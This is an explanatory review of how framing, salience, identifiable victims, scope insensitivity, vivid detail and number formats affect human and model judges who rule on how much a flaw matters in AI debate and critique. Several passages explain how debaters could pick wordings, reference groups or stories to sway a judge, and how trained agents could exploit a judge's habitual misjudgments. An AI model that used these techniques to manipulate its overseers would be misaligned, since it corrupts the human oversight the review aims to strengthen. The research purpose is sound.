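# How framing and salience affect human rulings on importance in AI debate and critique

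## What is a person asked to decide when AI systems argue or criticise?

Developers train and check AI systems partly by asking people to compare two answers or score one, and they use many such judgments to adjust the system. These judgments become less reliable as the work gets harder to assess. Someone rating a long computer program may be unable to tell whether it runs correctly, and will then reward programs that look right. Researchers call the problem of supervising work that the supervisor cannot fully check "scalable oversight", and several of their proposals use more AI to help the person. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The judge is normally a person, though some experiments use a weaker AI model. A critic is an AI system that reports flaws in another system's output.

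### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and might be told, for example, to choose whoever gave the most true and useful information. Each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

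In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can still follow the point. The agents don't discuss beaches or the weather, because the debate follows a single line of objections, on the theory that strong players will choose the line that decides the matter. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues left for experiments to test.

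A verdict can serve as a training signal or as a decision. In the 2018 proposal it is a training signal. Because human time is expensive, a separate model learns to predict the human verdicts and judges most of the debates, and after training the agent can answer without a debate. In the other use, a company or a hospital reads the exchange and acts on the verdict. A judge who misjudges how much a flaw matters in one decision makes one mistake, but if the judge does so habitually during training, the agents can learn to exploit it.

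In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people played every role in debates over questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The experimenters assigned each debater one of two answers to defend, only one of them correct. The judge began by putting a probability on each answer. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, and then everyone took turns. A speech could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were verbatim. After each round, the judge revised the probabilities and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue.

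A judge scores log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally puts on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once scores about −0.32 with 80% on the correct answer and −1 with 50%. Judges do best on average by reporting their real confidence. A debater scores log₂ of the probability the judge gives to the debater's side, right or wrong, so that score depends only on the judge's opinion.

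Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The judge may question the expert but hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a model may learn to sound right to someone who cannot check its claims. They doubled the expert's length limits to give the judge as much text per round as in a debate, so any advantage of debate measures what the opponent contributes.

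When the debaters are AI systems, the scores become rewards. In the setup described in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge who ends up 75% confident in answer A gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. Some newer experiments also record the judge's initial belief, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) does, to count how often a debate corrects a wrong belief and how often it makes a right one wrong.

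### Critics

A critic can point out flaws in an answer without offering a rival one. OpenAI built two early critics. For one, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to find fault with summaries of stories and articles. Paid raters saw a question, a summary and eight criticisms from the model. They could adopt, edit or ignore each criticism and add their own. Then they scored the summary from 1 to 7 and rated the severity of every flaw from minor to critical.

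McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. Their critic reads a question and an answer, then writes comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the answer. Contractors rated several critiques of the same code, a second model learned to predict those ratings, and the critic was trained to write critiques that the second model scored highly. McAleese and colleagues also note that it is hard to compare a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but includes a false claim with one that makes two minor quibbles and no mistakes. They asked contractors separately whether a critique missed a severe problem and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, then asked for an overall helpfulness rating, which still required contractors to weigh missed problems against invented bugs and nitpicks.

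The roles of critic and debater have since become more alike. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Google DeepMind model both to solve mathematics problems as "Alice" and to criticise the solutions as "Bob". (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, so the judge is also a model.) The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. A longer version allows Alice a rebuttal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a similar setup, in which the judge sees the problem, the proposed answer and the critic's argument.

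Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for Bob. In one, they asked Bob for the strongest evidence against Alice's solution. In the other, they asked Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only "material flaws". The word "material" causes little trouble in mathematics, where the judge only has to decide whether the final answer is right. But for a summary, a business plan or a medical device, somebody has to decide which flaws are material.

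### Facts and importance

A claim of fact is one that a person can check against a source, and designers of debates take care to supply the source. Michael and colleagues provided highlighted quotations, and the debaters in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* may have to back a claim with a link to a scientific paper or with code that the judge can run. Irving and colleagues thought a way to check the facts was indispensable, because a debate about a coin toss isn't useful if nobody ever reveals the coin.

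A ruling on importance is a judge's decision about how much an agreed fact, risk or flaw should count. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) asks social scientists to run experiments on human judges, with people standing in for the AI debaters. It also takes up the holiday question, with a larger tree of possible objections and replies. Some replies add a new fact, such as that medication can help with jet lag. Others accept the fact and dispute its weight: "Insignificant compared to trip length", or just "Insignificant". A travel guide can't settle disputes about weight, because they depend on how much this traveller minds a long flight.

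Suppose a hospital is considering a new AI model that screens patients for a serious illness. The model misses the illness in 12 of every 10,000 patients it screens, compared with 8 for the present system. The hospital wants the new model for another reason, such as faster results. Two AI debaters argue over whether this flaw should block release, or a critic reports the flaw, and the judge must decide whether it should block release.

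The debate may well begin with facts. In a single trial of 10,000 patients, a gap between 12 and 8 could easily be chance, and a competent debater would say so. Suppose larger trials have confirmed both rates. The debater who favours release can't deny them, because the opponent would produce the test records and win. The best remaining reply is "true, but minor", and the opponent answers that it is serious. If debate works as its designers hope, and false claims lose, then better fact-checking should often lead good debaters to argue about how much the facts matter.

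A ruling on how much weight a point deserves usually can't be checked against a known correct answer. A hospital can create one by writing a rule in advance, for example that no replacement may miss more cases than the system it replaces, and the judge is then back to checking a fact. Irving and Askell listed known true answers as a requirement for a useful test of debate, because the experimenter can't otherwise tell whether the debate succeeded. They also warned that facts and values do not separate cleanly. *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on the mistakes human raters make, assumes outputs whose true quality somebody could in theory know. Kenton and colleagues name subjective value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks where this kind of oversight matters most, but run their experiments on mathematics, where an answer checker can score the judge. That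 is a sensible way to begin, but it leaves rulings on importance largely untested.

Irving and colleagues had a related doubt in 2018, because a debate follows one line of argument while many judgments require a person to combine several. They thought debate would work when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but were unsure about other cases. The decision to release the screening model is one of those other cases, since it requires weighing four more missed illnesses per 10,000 against quicker results for everybody, and the two have no common unit. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to penalise a debater for one refuted point even if other points survive, but foresaw that a judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had exposed a weaker one as misleading. Debaters can also argue that the alternatives are too different to rank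 with confidence. Under the 2018 proposal, the judge should reward an admission of ignorance if the debater can justify it.

### Equivalence framing, emphasis framing and salience

When the facts are fixed and a person must rule on their weight, the way a debater describes them can affect the ruling. Researchers call this framing, though Druckman (2001) complained that the term tends to lack a consistent definition. It is useful to distinguish two kinds. Equivalence framing describes the same fact in logically equivalent ways, such as "10% die" or "90% survive". Emphasis framing stresses some true considerations over others, so the descriptions are not equivalent. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) classifies changes of scale, such as giving a figure per day instead of per year, as equivalence framing, and the story of a single case as emphasis framing.

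The screening model, at 2 million patients a year, allows at least five accurate descriptions.

| Description | Where it comes from | What it leaves out when it stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| "50% more missed cases" | 12 is one and a half times 8 | How rare a miss is under either system |
| "4 more per 10,000" | 12 − 8 | That the present system already misses 8 |
| "99.88% handled correctly against 99.92%" | 9,988 and 9,992 of 10,000, counting only misses as errors | Nothing in the two rates, though the reader must subtract to find the misses |
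| "800 more people a year" | 4 for each of 200 groups of 10,000 | The 2 million patients, and the 1,600 whom the present system misses |
| The story of one missed patient | One of the 12 | How many others there are, and that the present system has such patients too |

Whether two of these descriptions are equivalent depends on what else the judge can see. "4 more per 10,000" could describe a rise from 0 to 4 or from 1,000 to 1,004, so on its own it gives less information than the two rates. If the judge has the full record, with both rates and the number of patients, all four numerical descriptions can be calculated from it. A judge with that record who blocks release after reading "50% more missed cases", but would have allowed it after reading "99.88% against 99.92%", has given two answers to the same question. We can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which.

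This rests on description invariance, the principle that a preference should not depend on how the options are worded if the outcomes are the same. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) traces the principle to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Researchers can use it to detect some errors in judgment even when they don't have a full set of right answers. Irving and Askell applied the same reasoning to an experiment in which researchers sent out some 5,000 job applications and varied only the names. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call back, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference.

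Some researchers do not accept the principle as a general rule. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* denies that logical equivalence is a universal norm of rational behaviour, and Kühberger himself sees framing effects more as a sign of adaptive thinking than as plain irrationality. One good reason for doubt is that a speaker's choice of wording conveys information. As Brugman explains, a speaker who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that a third do not, may be revealing a view of the policy. A patient who hears a doctor say "90% survive" can reasonably take it as encouragement.

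That defence is weaker in a debate with assigned sides. The judge already knows which answer each debater has to defend, so a debater's choice of "50% more" over "4 more per 10,000" reveals very little. The defence is stronger for a critic. If a critic that has proved reliable leads with the most alarming accurate figure, that choice might reflect a real assessment of severity, and a judge could give it some weight.

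Emphasis framing is harder to judge. Kühberger notes that description invariance does not apply to it, because the descriptions bring up different considerations. In the example he takes from Druckman, government help for the poor can be presented as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending, and both are relevant. The story of the missed patient also brings up a relevant consideration. A judge can learn from it what a miss involves, perhaps a year of false reassurance and treatment that came too late, which the counts do not show. A judge who had thought of a miss as a short delay might then change the ruling for a good reason.

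Most framing outside the laboratory is emphasis framing, and so is most of the framing studied in political communication research. About nine in ten of the frames in the experiments that Brugman and a colleague reviewed were emphasis frames. Debate formats encourage it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges. Each side opened with true facts from a detective story, and the instructions gave each debater the facts that favoured its own suspect.

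A story can also change a ruling without teaching the judge anything, by changing salience, which is how strongly a feature draws attention compared with the other features in view. The judge pays more attention to the single patient and less to the faster results, despite remembering both. Equivalent wordings can shift salience too. With "99.88% handled correctly", the reader has to work out the share of patients who were missed.

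A judge may give the same ruling whether a story taught them something or only shifted their attention. Changing the story can sometimes show which happened. Suppose the judge has the full record, and the story about a patient whom the new model missed is replaced with one about a patient whom the present system missed, with the same illness and the same delay. Both stories give the same information about what a miss does to a person, but the second counts against the present system. If the ruling changes with the choice of patient, the information in the stories cannot be the reason.

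## Do a named victim and vivid detail outweigh large numbers?

A debater who wants a flaw to look serious can describe one person it harms instead of counting everyone it harms. This may work because of what psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect, in which people give more help to a specific victim than to victims they know only as a number. The standard example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent more than $700,000 for her rescue. Small and Loewenstein (2003) point out in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

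Jessica's case doesn't show why people gave. They knew her age and had seen her face, and because she was the only child in the well, rescuing her would save everyone in danger. Small and Loewenstein noted that nearly every way of identifying a victim has this problem. Even a name tells people something, and they may respond to that information rather than to the fact that the victim is a particular person.

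### A victim chosen but not described

Small and Loewenstein ran a laboratory experiment that singled out a victim without revealing anything about them. The 76 students who took part each began a game with $10 in tokens. They then drew cards, and half the cards took away all of the holder's money. Players who kept their money could give some of it to one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Those who drew the number before deciding how much to give gave $3.42 on average, and those who decided before drawing it gave $2.12. About 46% of the first group gave at least half their money, compared with 19% of the second.

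They then tried the idea on 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh. Each person earned $5 for an unrelated survey and received a letter asking for money to build a house for a poor family. The letter described four families and said the charity either "has already decided" or "will decide" which of them would get the house. Neither version named the chosen family. People gave $2.93 when the charity had decided and $2.33 when it had not. A separate group of 42 students read one letter or the other, and the wording made no difference to how needy they thought the family would be or how likely the money was to reach it.

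The experiments are well designed, but the statistical evidence is modest. If the timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the laboratory about one time in fifty, and a gap as large as the one in the field about one time in twenty. In the laboratory, Small and Loewenstein also assigned whole sessions to one version or the other, so the students' responses were not fully independent. They could not show that sympathy caused the gap, because the 42 students reported about as much sympathy for a family still to be chosen as for one already chosen.

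If the effect carries over to rulings on importance, a judge would give more weight to "the 12 patients whom the model missed last month" than to "the 12 patients whom the model will miss next month", even though the judge knows nothing about any of them.

### Rokia and the statistics

Most later research used a stronger treatment, with a name, a photograph and a short story. In the best-known example, *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at and around a university in Pennsylvania $5 for a survey about technology and handed them a letter from the charity Save the Children. One version of the letter had a picture of Rokia, a 7-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave facts about food shortages, including that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed immediate help.

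In the first study, Small and colleagues asked half of the 121 participants to read a short lesson before the letter. It explained that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, and used Jessica McClure as the example. Without the lesson, people who read about Rokia gave $2.83 and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. With it, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36 while gifts in response to the statistics stayed almost the same, at $1.26, so the lesson made people consistent only by making them less generous to Rokia.

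Small and colleagues found the same one-sided change in two other ways. People who saw the story and the statistics together gave $1.43, against $2.38 for the story alone and $1.14 for the statistics alone. In another study, people did arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings before reading either Rokia's story or the statistics. Those who answered the questions about feelings and then read about Rokia gave $2.34, while the other three groups averaged between $1.19 and $1.54. Every group did one of the two tasks first, so we can't tell whether the arithmetic lowered giving or the questions about feelings raised it.

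They also tested whether the wording of the lesson mattered. Ninety-nine people read the same fact in one of two wordings, either that people react more strongly to specific individuals or that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference to how much they gave, but with about 25 people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up.

Small and colleagues explain these results by saying that a single child arouses sympathy, and that deliberate thought can suppress sympathy but can't create it for a statistic. Their own measurements only partly support this. In the first study, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, although the Rokia readers' feelings better predicted how much they gave.

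The result makes it difficult to correct a judge. Small and colleagues say that nobody knows the right amount to give, so the only error anyone can demonstrate is inconsistency. A judge warned about moving stories may become consistent by giving every harm too little weight.

The two letters also differed in what they said a donation would do, not only in whether the victim was identifiable. The letter about Rokia promised that the money would go to her and improve her life. The letter with the statistics described droughts and displaced populations without saying what five dollars could do about them. A donor who wanted to do some definite good had a reason to prefer the letter about Rokia.

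### The effect shrinks

A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley pooled 41 comparisons from earlier experiments. It found an average correlation of .05 between identifying the victim and the help people gave or said they would give, which is about a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of the people who see only statistics would give more than $2, an effect of this size means that about 54% of those who see an identified victim would. I estimate that the effect in the first Rokia study was around eight times as large.

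The correlation was .10 for a single identified victim and not statistically distinguishable from zero for identified groups. The effect was most reliable when the victim was a child in poverty shown in a photograph and when people were asked for real money. Lee and Feeley left out the 2003 experiments in which victims were chosen but not described, so their average isn't direct evidence about that weaker form of the effect.

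If researchers publish successful experiments but not failed ones, the average of the published results will be too high. This is called publication bias. Lee and Feeley found little sign of it, but Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with newer methods and disagreed. In a signed peer review of later work, Feldman summarises the reanalysis as finding moderate evidence of publication bias and a correlation of .002 after correcting for it.

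The correction is open to dispute. Raiyan (2026) reports in *Narrative over Numbers* that the reanalysis used robust Bayesian methods, which average over several statistical models, including one in which the effect is exactly zero. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a critique of one such method, argues that it pulls estimates towards zero twice, once through its starting assumptions about the size of real effects and again through the weight it gives to the model with no effect. If so, a result near zero is not enough to show that the true average effect is near zero.

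This is a fair warning about the figure of .002, but there is other evidence against a large effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, point out that the three most statistically powerful studies in Lee and Feeley's collection all found almost no effect, even before any correction. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004.

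Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the Rokia comparison in a preregistered study. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists it as a failed replication of *Sympathy and callousness*. The type of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3%. But their donations were hypothetical, whereas the people who read about Rokia in the original study had five one-dollar bills in their hands.

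That objection doesn't apply to the second failed replication, because the original study also used hypothetical contributions. That study came from Kogut and Ritov (2005). *The "identified victim" effect* found that identification raises giving mainly when there is one victim. Majumder and colleagues recruited 2,003 Americans online and told them about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and pictures. An expensive drug could save the child or children if donors raised $500,000. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and chose how much to give. Identification made no difference for one child or for eight. In the original, the interaction between identification and the number of victims accounted for about 6% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. In the replication, it accounted for none.

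Majumder and colleagues changed the answer scale. The original study let people name any sum, but theirs stopped at $5. Many participants chose that maximum, so the scale may have hidden some differences at the top. It still detected a difference in an added condition, where participants offered about a quarter of a standard deviation less for an identified Russian child than for an identified American child. A debater who can choose the example might therefore gain more from the choice of victim than from identifying a victim at all.

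Other teams have also struggled to find the effect. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) ran two experiments with about 2,000 people in total and found no significant difference between appeals about an individual and appeals about many people. Feldman lists three studies by Moche and Västfjäll, with 1,508 people from different countries, in which identification had no overall effect on any measure. Bekkers (2026), in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*, writes that Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis no longer reflects the state of knowledge and that later researchers have reached very different conclusions.

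A recent test with real money provides the best remaining evidence for the effect, though that evidence is weak. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, showed 460 people a video of about five and a half minutes on hunger and displacement in Somalia. One version told the stories of individuals, with photographs. Another used charts and statistics, and a third took half its content from each. Viewers could then donate any part of a $2 bonus. They gave $1.02 after the stories, $0.86 after the charts and $0.75 after the mixture. Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant. As in the Rokia studies, people gave less when a story came with statistics than when it appeared alone. But the mixed video also had only half as much story, so the statistics may not be why they gave less.

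When a language model judges a debate, the effect seems to depend heavily on the model. Raiyan gave versions of the classic experiments to 16 models current in early 2026 and asked each to allocate up to $5. On average, the models favoured the identified victim by 0.22 standard deviations. Some models trained to follow instructions did so by as much as 1.56, while models specialised for reasoning went as far as 0.85 in the opposite direction. Asking models to think step by step raised the average effect from 0.15 to 0.41. Only an instruction to reason as a utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, reliably removed it.

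Lee and Feeley's uncorrected estimate of the effect of a single victim on people is a correlation of 0.10, which corresponds to about 0.20 standard deviations and is about equal to the models' average. Raiyan describes the models' average as about twice the human one because Raiyan treats the 0.10 as standard deviations. If the true human effect is close to zero, the models are more susceptible than people.

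### One child or eight, 2,000 birds or 200,000

In their null result, Majumder and colleagues noticed that people offered about as much for one sick child as for eight, although the same $500,000 would save either the one or all eight. This suggests that the number of victims counted for little, which researchers call insensitivity to scale, or scope. It differs from favouritism towards an identified victim, and it could affect a judge even when no victim is named.

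In the most famous demonstration, published in 1993, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 among people told that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, $78 among those told 20,000, and $88 among those told 200,000. The questionnaire also described these numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2% of the bird population. Someone who cared about the population's survival rather than each bird could reasonably have treated all three as small. Later surveys have often found that people will pay more for a larger benefit, though usually far less than in proportion.

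Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) studied how the share of at-risk people saved affects people's judgments. When they asked people to compare programmes that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp, people preferred the programme in a camp of 11,000 to the one in a camp of 250,000. In another study, they asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 lives (about $1,100 each) when 15,000 people were at risk, and 100,000 lives (about $100 each) when 290,000 were.

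According to Small (2010), people generally value a single life much less when the population at risk is large than when it is small. This may also explain part of the identifiable-victim effect. Small and Loewenstein note that an identified victim is her own reference group, so helping her solves the whole problem that people are considering. The earlier research they review supports this explanation much more strongly than it supports vividness.

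*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* treats the preference for proportions as an error, arguing that knowing about people we can't help should not make us less willing to help those we can. This seems right when the numbers are certain and nothing else differs. In practice, the proportion helped can indicate other differences that matter. Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 might keep a community alive, and a programme that reaches 2% of those in need may look badly run.

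Fetherstonhaugh's result has had a mixed reception. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, in *Numbing or sensitization*, set out to replicate both studies, and Majumder and colleagues cite that attempt as a reason for caution about the original. Evidence also conflicts on compassion fade, the stronger claim that people give less as the number of victims rises. Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many*, pooled 95 samples with 13,259 people and found that larger groups of victims drew less help. Meier (2025), a later paper listed by Bekkers, examined real online donations and concluded that they contradict compassion fade. Quantity had no effect on Raiyan's language models.

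The effect of the reference group is probably the most useful of these findings to a debater seeking a ruling on importance. Suppose that 60 of every 10,000 patients whom the hospital screens have the illness. The debater against release can say that the new model misses 20% of sick patients and the present system about 13%. The other debater can say that the new model misses 0.12% of the patients it screens and the present system 0.08%. Both statements are accurate and describe the same difference of four more missed patients per 10,000 screened.

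### Vivid detail

A message is vivid when it uses concrete language, pictures, or a scene that is easy to imagine. A named victim usually makes a message more vivid, but a message can be vivid without one, as when it includes a photograph of a damaged machine. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little support for the common assumption that vivid messages persuade better. Concrete wording did not reliably persuade better than dull wording, and neither did adding pictures or using video reliably help. Case histories often did outweigh statistics, but Taylor and Thompson suspected that this was because people make poor use of statistics, since vivid case histories did not clearly persuade better than dull ones.

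They found better evidence for salience than for vividness. When people look at several things at once and one draws more attention, they tend to give it more weight. In many vividness experiments, each participant saw only one message, either vivid or dull. A debate judge sees two cases side by side, so if only one is vivid, it may gain an advantage that those experiments could not detect.

A 2016 meta-analysis by Blondé and Girandola, which had three more decades of experiments to draw on, found a small average advantage for vivid messages. An average can hide opposite reactions. In the first experiment of *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly*, 299 British and American participants read either an abstract or a concrete description of a charitable cause. The researchers expected people who value loyalty highly to give more after the concrete description,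 and people who value it little to give more after the abstract one. Judging by its title, the paper found that pattern overall. A debater who knows something about the judge could choose between abstract and concrete descriptions accordingly.

Even a reliable advantage for vivid messages would be hard to interpret, because vivid messages, like the story of the missed patient, often carry more information. "She burned her hand" is duller than "she burned her hand so badly that she couldn't hold a cup for a month", but it also omits how serious the burn was. For a fair test, the dull version has to contain the same facts, for example "a burn to the hand, with loss of grip for 30 days". Small and Loewenstein isolated the effect of identity by varying only when the victim was chosen. Vividness can't be isolated as neatly, because almost any added detail implies some further fact.

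Freling and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 studies on whether anecdotes or statistics persuade better, and found that the answer depends on how emotionally involved people are. Anecdotes have the advantage when a threat is severe, when the subject is health, or when the decision affects the person making it. Otherwise statistics tend to persuade better, including when people choose on behalf of others. The hospital's judge is deciding about a severe threat to health, but on behalf of other people, and these averages don't show which factor would matter more.

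### From donations to rulings

Nearly all of this evidence concerns gifts of money, intentions to help, or attitudes. A donor with five dollars can't feed 11 million people, so giving the same amount whether the number is one or 11 million may reflect a sensible view of what five dollars can do. That reasoning doesn't apply to the judge who rules on the screening model, because the ruling applies to every patient, so judges could be more sensitive to numbers than donors are. But judges could also be freer to follow a moving story, because they usually give up nothing by deciding that a flaw is serious, while donors give up money.

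The identifiable-victim effect is the least promising of these tools for a debater. If it shifted rulings as much as it shifted giving in Lee and Feeley's uncorrected average, and judges were otherwise evenly split, it would change the verdict of about four judges in a hundred. The large replications suggest it would change fewer. Insensitivity to scale is better supported, since people seldom value a benefit in proportion to its size, but how insensitive they are varies a great deal with the question. Anecdotes have an advantage only under some conditions, and some of that advantage is probably the legitimate effect of extra information.

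Lee-Robbins and Adar came closest to measuring a ruling on importance. They asked viewers to rate how important the situation in Somalia was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after watching the video. The average rating across the three versions combined rose from 2.8 to 3.9, and viewers' ratings afterwards predicted how much they gave. But few viewers had known much about Somalia before, and all of them had just learned a good deal about it, so a higher rating may have been the right response to the facts.

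## Do wording and number format change how large a risk seems?

The best-known effect of wording has replicated much better than the identifiable-victim effect. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme's result was certain, and the other's was a gamble. They described the results to 152 students as lives saved and to another 155 as deaths.

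| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

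They explained it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. The word "saved" encourages people to start from 600 deaths and count lives gained, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and count lives lost. Kühberger gives a later version of the theory in which a gain of *x* has a value of *x*^0.88. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 106, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain programme looks better. The curve for losses has the same shape but is steeper. Leaving the steepness aside, 400 certain deaths count for about 195 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths for about 186, so the gamble looks less bad. All these figures also leave out the theory's adjustment of probabilities.

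Later experiments found a smaller gap than the original 50 percentage points. In a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that Kühberger describes, 63% of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points. The Many Labs project, which ran the problem on 6,344 people in 36 samples and counted every result, found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) found an effect of 0.69 standard deviations among 88,181 people in 47 countries, though its size varied a good deal from country to country.

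Familiarity with the problem may slightly reduce the effect. In Rachev and colleagues' study, the 6,946 people who said they recognised the problem showed a smaller effect than those who didn't. But *Online panels in social science research* reports no such difference, although about a quarter of the workers in one of its samples had seen the problem before.

### "At least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", since the wording leaves out what happens to the other 400. They may likewise read "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the two wordings describe different programmes, and it is reasonable to prefer the one that might save more than 200.

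When Mandel asked people how they had understood such numbers, 64% said "at least" and 30% said "exactly". With the problem's original wording, 58% chose the certain gain and 26% the certain loss. When he added the word "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. This halved the gap from 32 percentage points to 16, but each group had only about 38 people, and chance alone could easily have produced the reduction.

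*Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) repeated the test with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" added. A colleague who uses "exactly" in a yearly classroom demonstration told Simmons and Nelson that 63% of his students chose the certain gain and 25% chose the certain loss. Mandel published a reply disputing what the replication showed.

A better way to remove the ambiguity is to say what happens to everybody. DeKay (2026) did this in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, a survey of 1,697 American adults who each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete wording, people took the gamble in 23.8% of choices about gains and 47.5% of choices about losses. With both outcomes spelled out, as in "200 people are saved and 400 people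 are not saved", the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Earlier studies with complete descriptions usually found no effect, but their samples were small.

Giving people the whole description removed more than half of the gap, but the "at least" reading can't explain the roughly ten points that remained. DeKay suggests that "not saved" sounds milder than "die". In the version that best fitted the data, a sure outcome described only as people not being saved counted about a quarter as much as one described as people dying.

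DeKay's survey also shows how much a speaker can sway choices by leaving out half of each description. Some people read only the good side of the certain option and only the bad side of the gamble, and they chose the gamble 11% of the time. Others read only the bad side of the certain option and only the good side of the gamble, and they chose the gamble 62% of the time. Both groups read about gains, and the gap between them was as large as the one Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981.

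### One figure instead of a gamble

A judge's ruling on the hospital's screening model is closer to attribute framing, in which a speaker describes a single feature in positive or negative terms, such as 99.88% of patients handled correctly or 0.12% missed, because the judge isn't choosing between a certainty and a gamble.

In 1982, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offers better long-term survival but carries an immediate risk of death. When the physicians read that 90% of patients survive the first month after surgery, 84% chose surgery, compared with 50% when they read that 10% die in that month.

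Kühberger considers attribute framing reliable but knows of no meta-analysis covering the whole field. A meta-analysis of attribute framing on food found a large effect on people's attitudes (0.82 standard deviations) and almost none on their intentions (0.05). In campaign messages, stressing the benefits of acting instead of the harms of not acting changes their persuasiveness by only about 0.1. A debate judge only has to state an opinion, not act on it, so the larger figure for attitudes may be the better guide.

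### Percentages, counts and denominators

Suppose two debaters agree to talk about misses and never about successes. They still have to choose how to write the number.

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent questionnaires to 1,487 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess whether psychiatric patients are likely to hurt someone, and 409 replied. Some read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients commit a violent act after discharge, and 41% of them would have refused to discharge the patient. Others read that such patients have a 20% chance of doing so, and 21% would have refused. Slovic and colleagues think the count brings more frightening images to mind. Someone who reads "20 out of 100" may picture twenty violent people, whereas "20%" describes one patient who will probably do nothing.

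Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues point out in *Communicating violence risk* that this explanation predicts a vivid description of the violence would also make clinicians more cautious. If the explanation is right, the count is a mild form of the vivid detail that debaters can add in words.

The clinicians also judged the same patients less likely to be violent when the answer form offered more choices among small probabilities, and instruction in how to make such judgments did not remove the difference. So whoever designs the rating form for a debate or critique also frames the risk, even if both AI systems present the evidence well.

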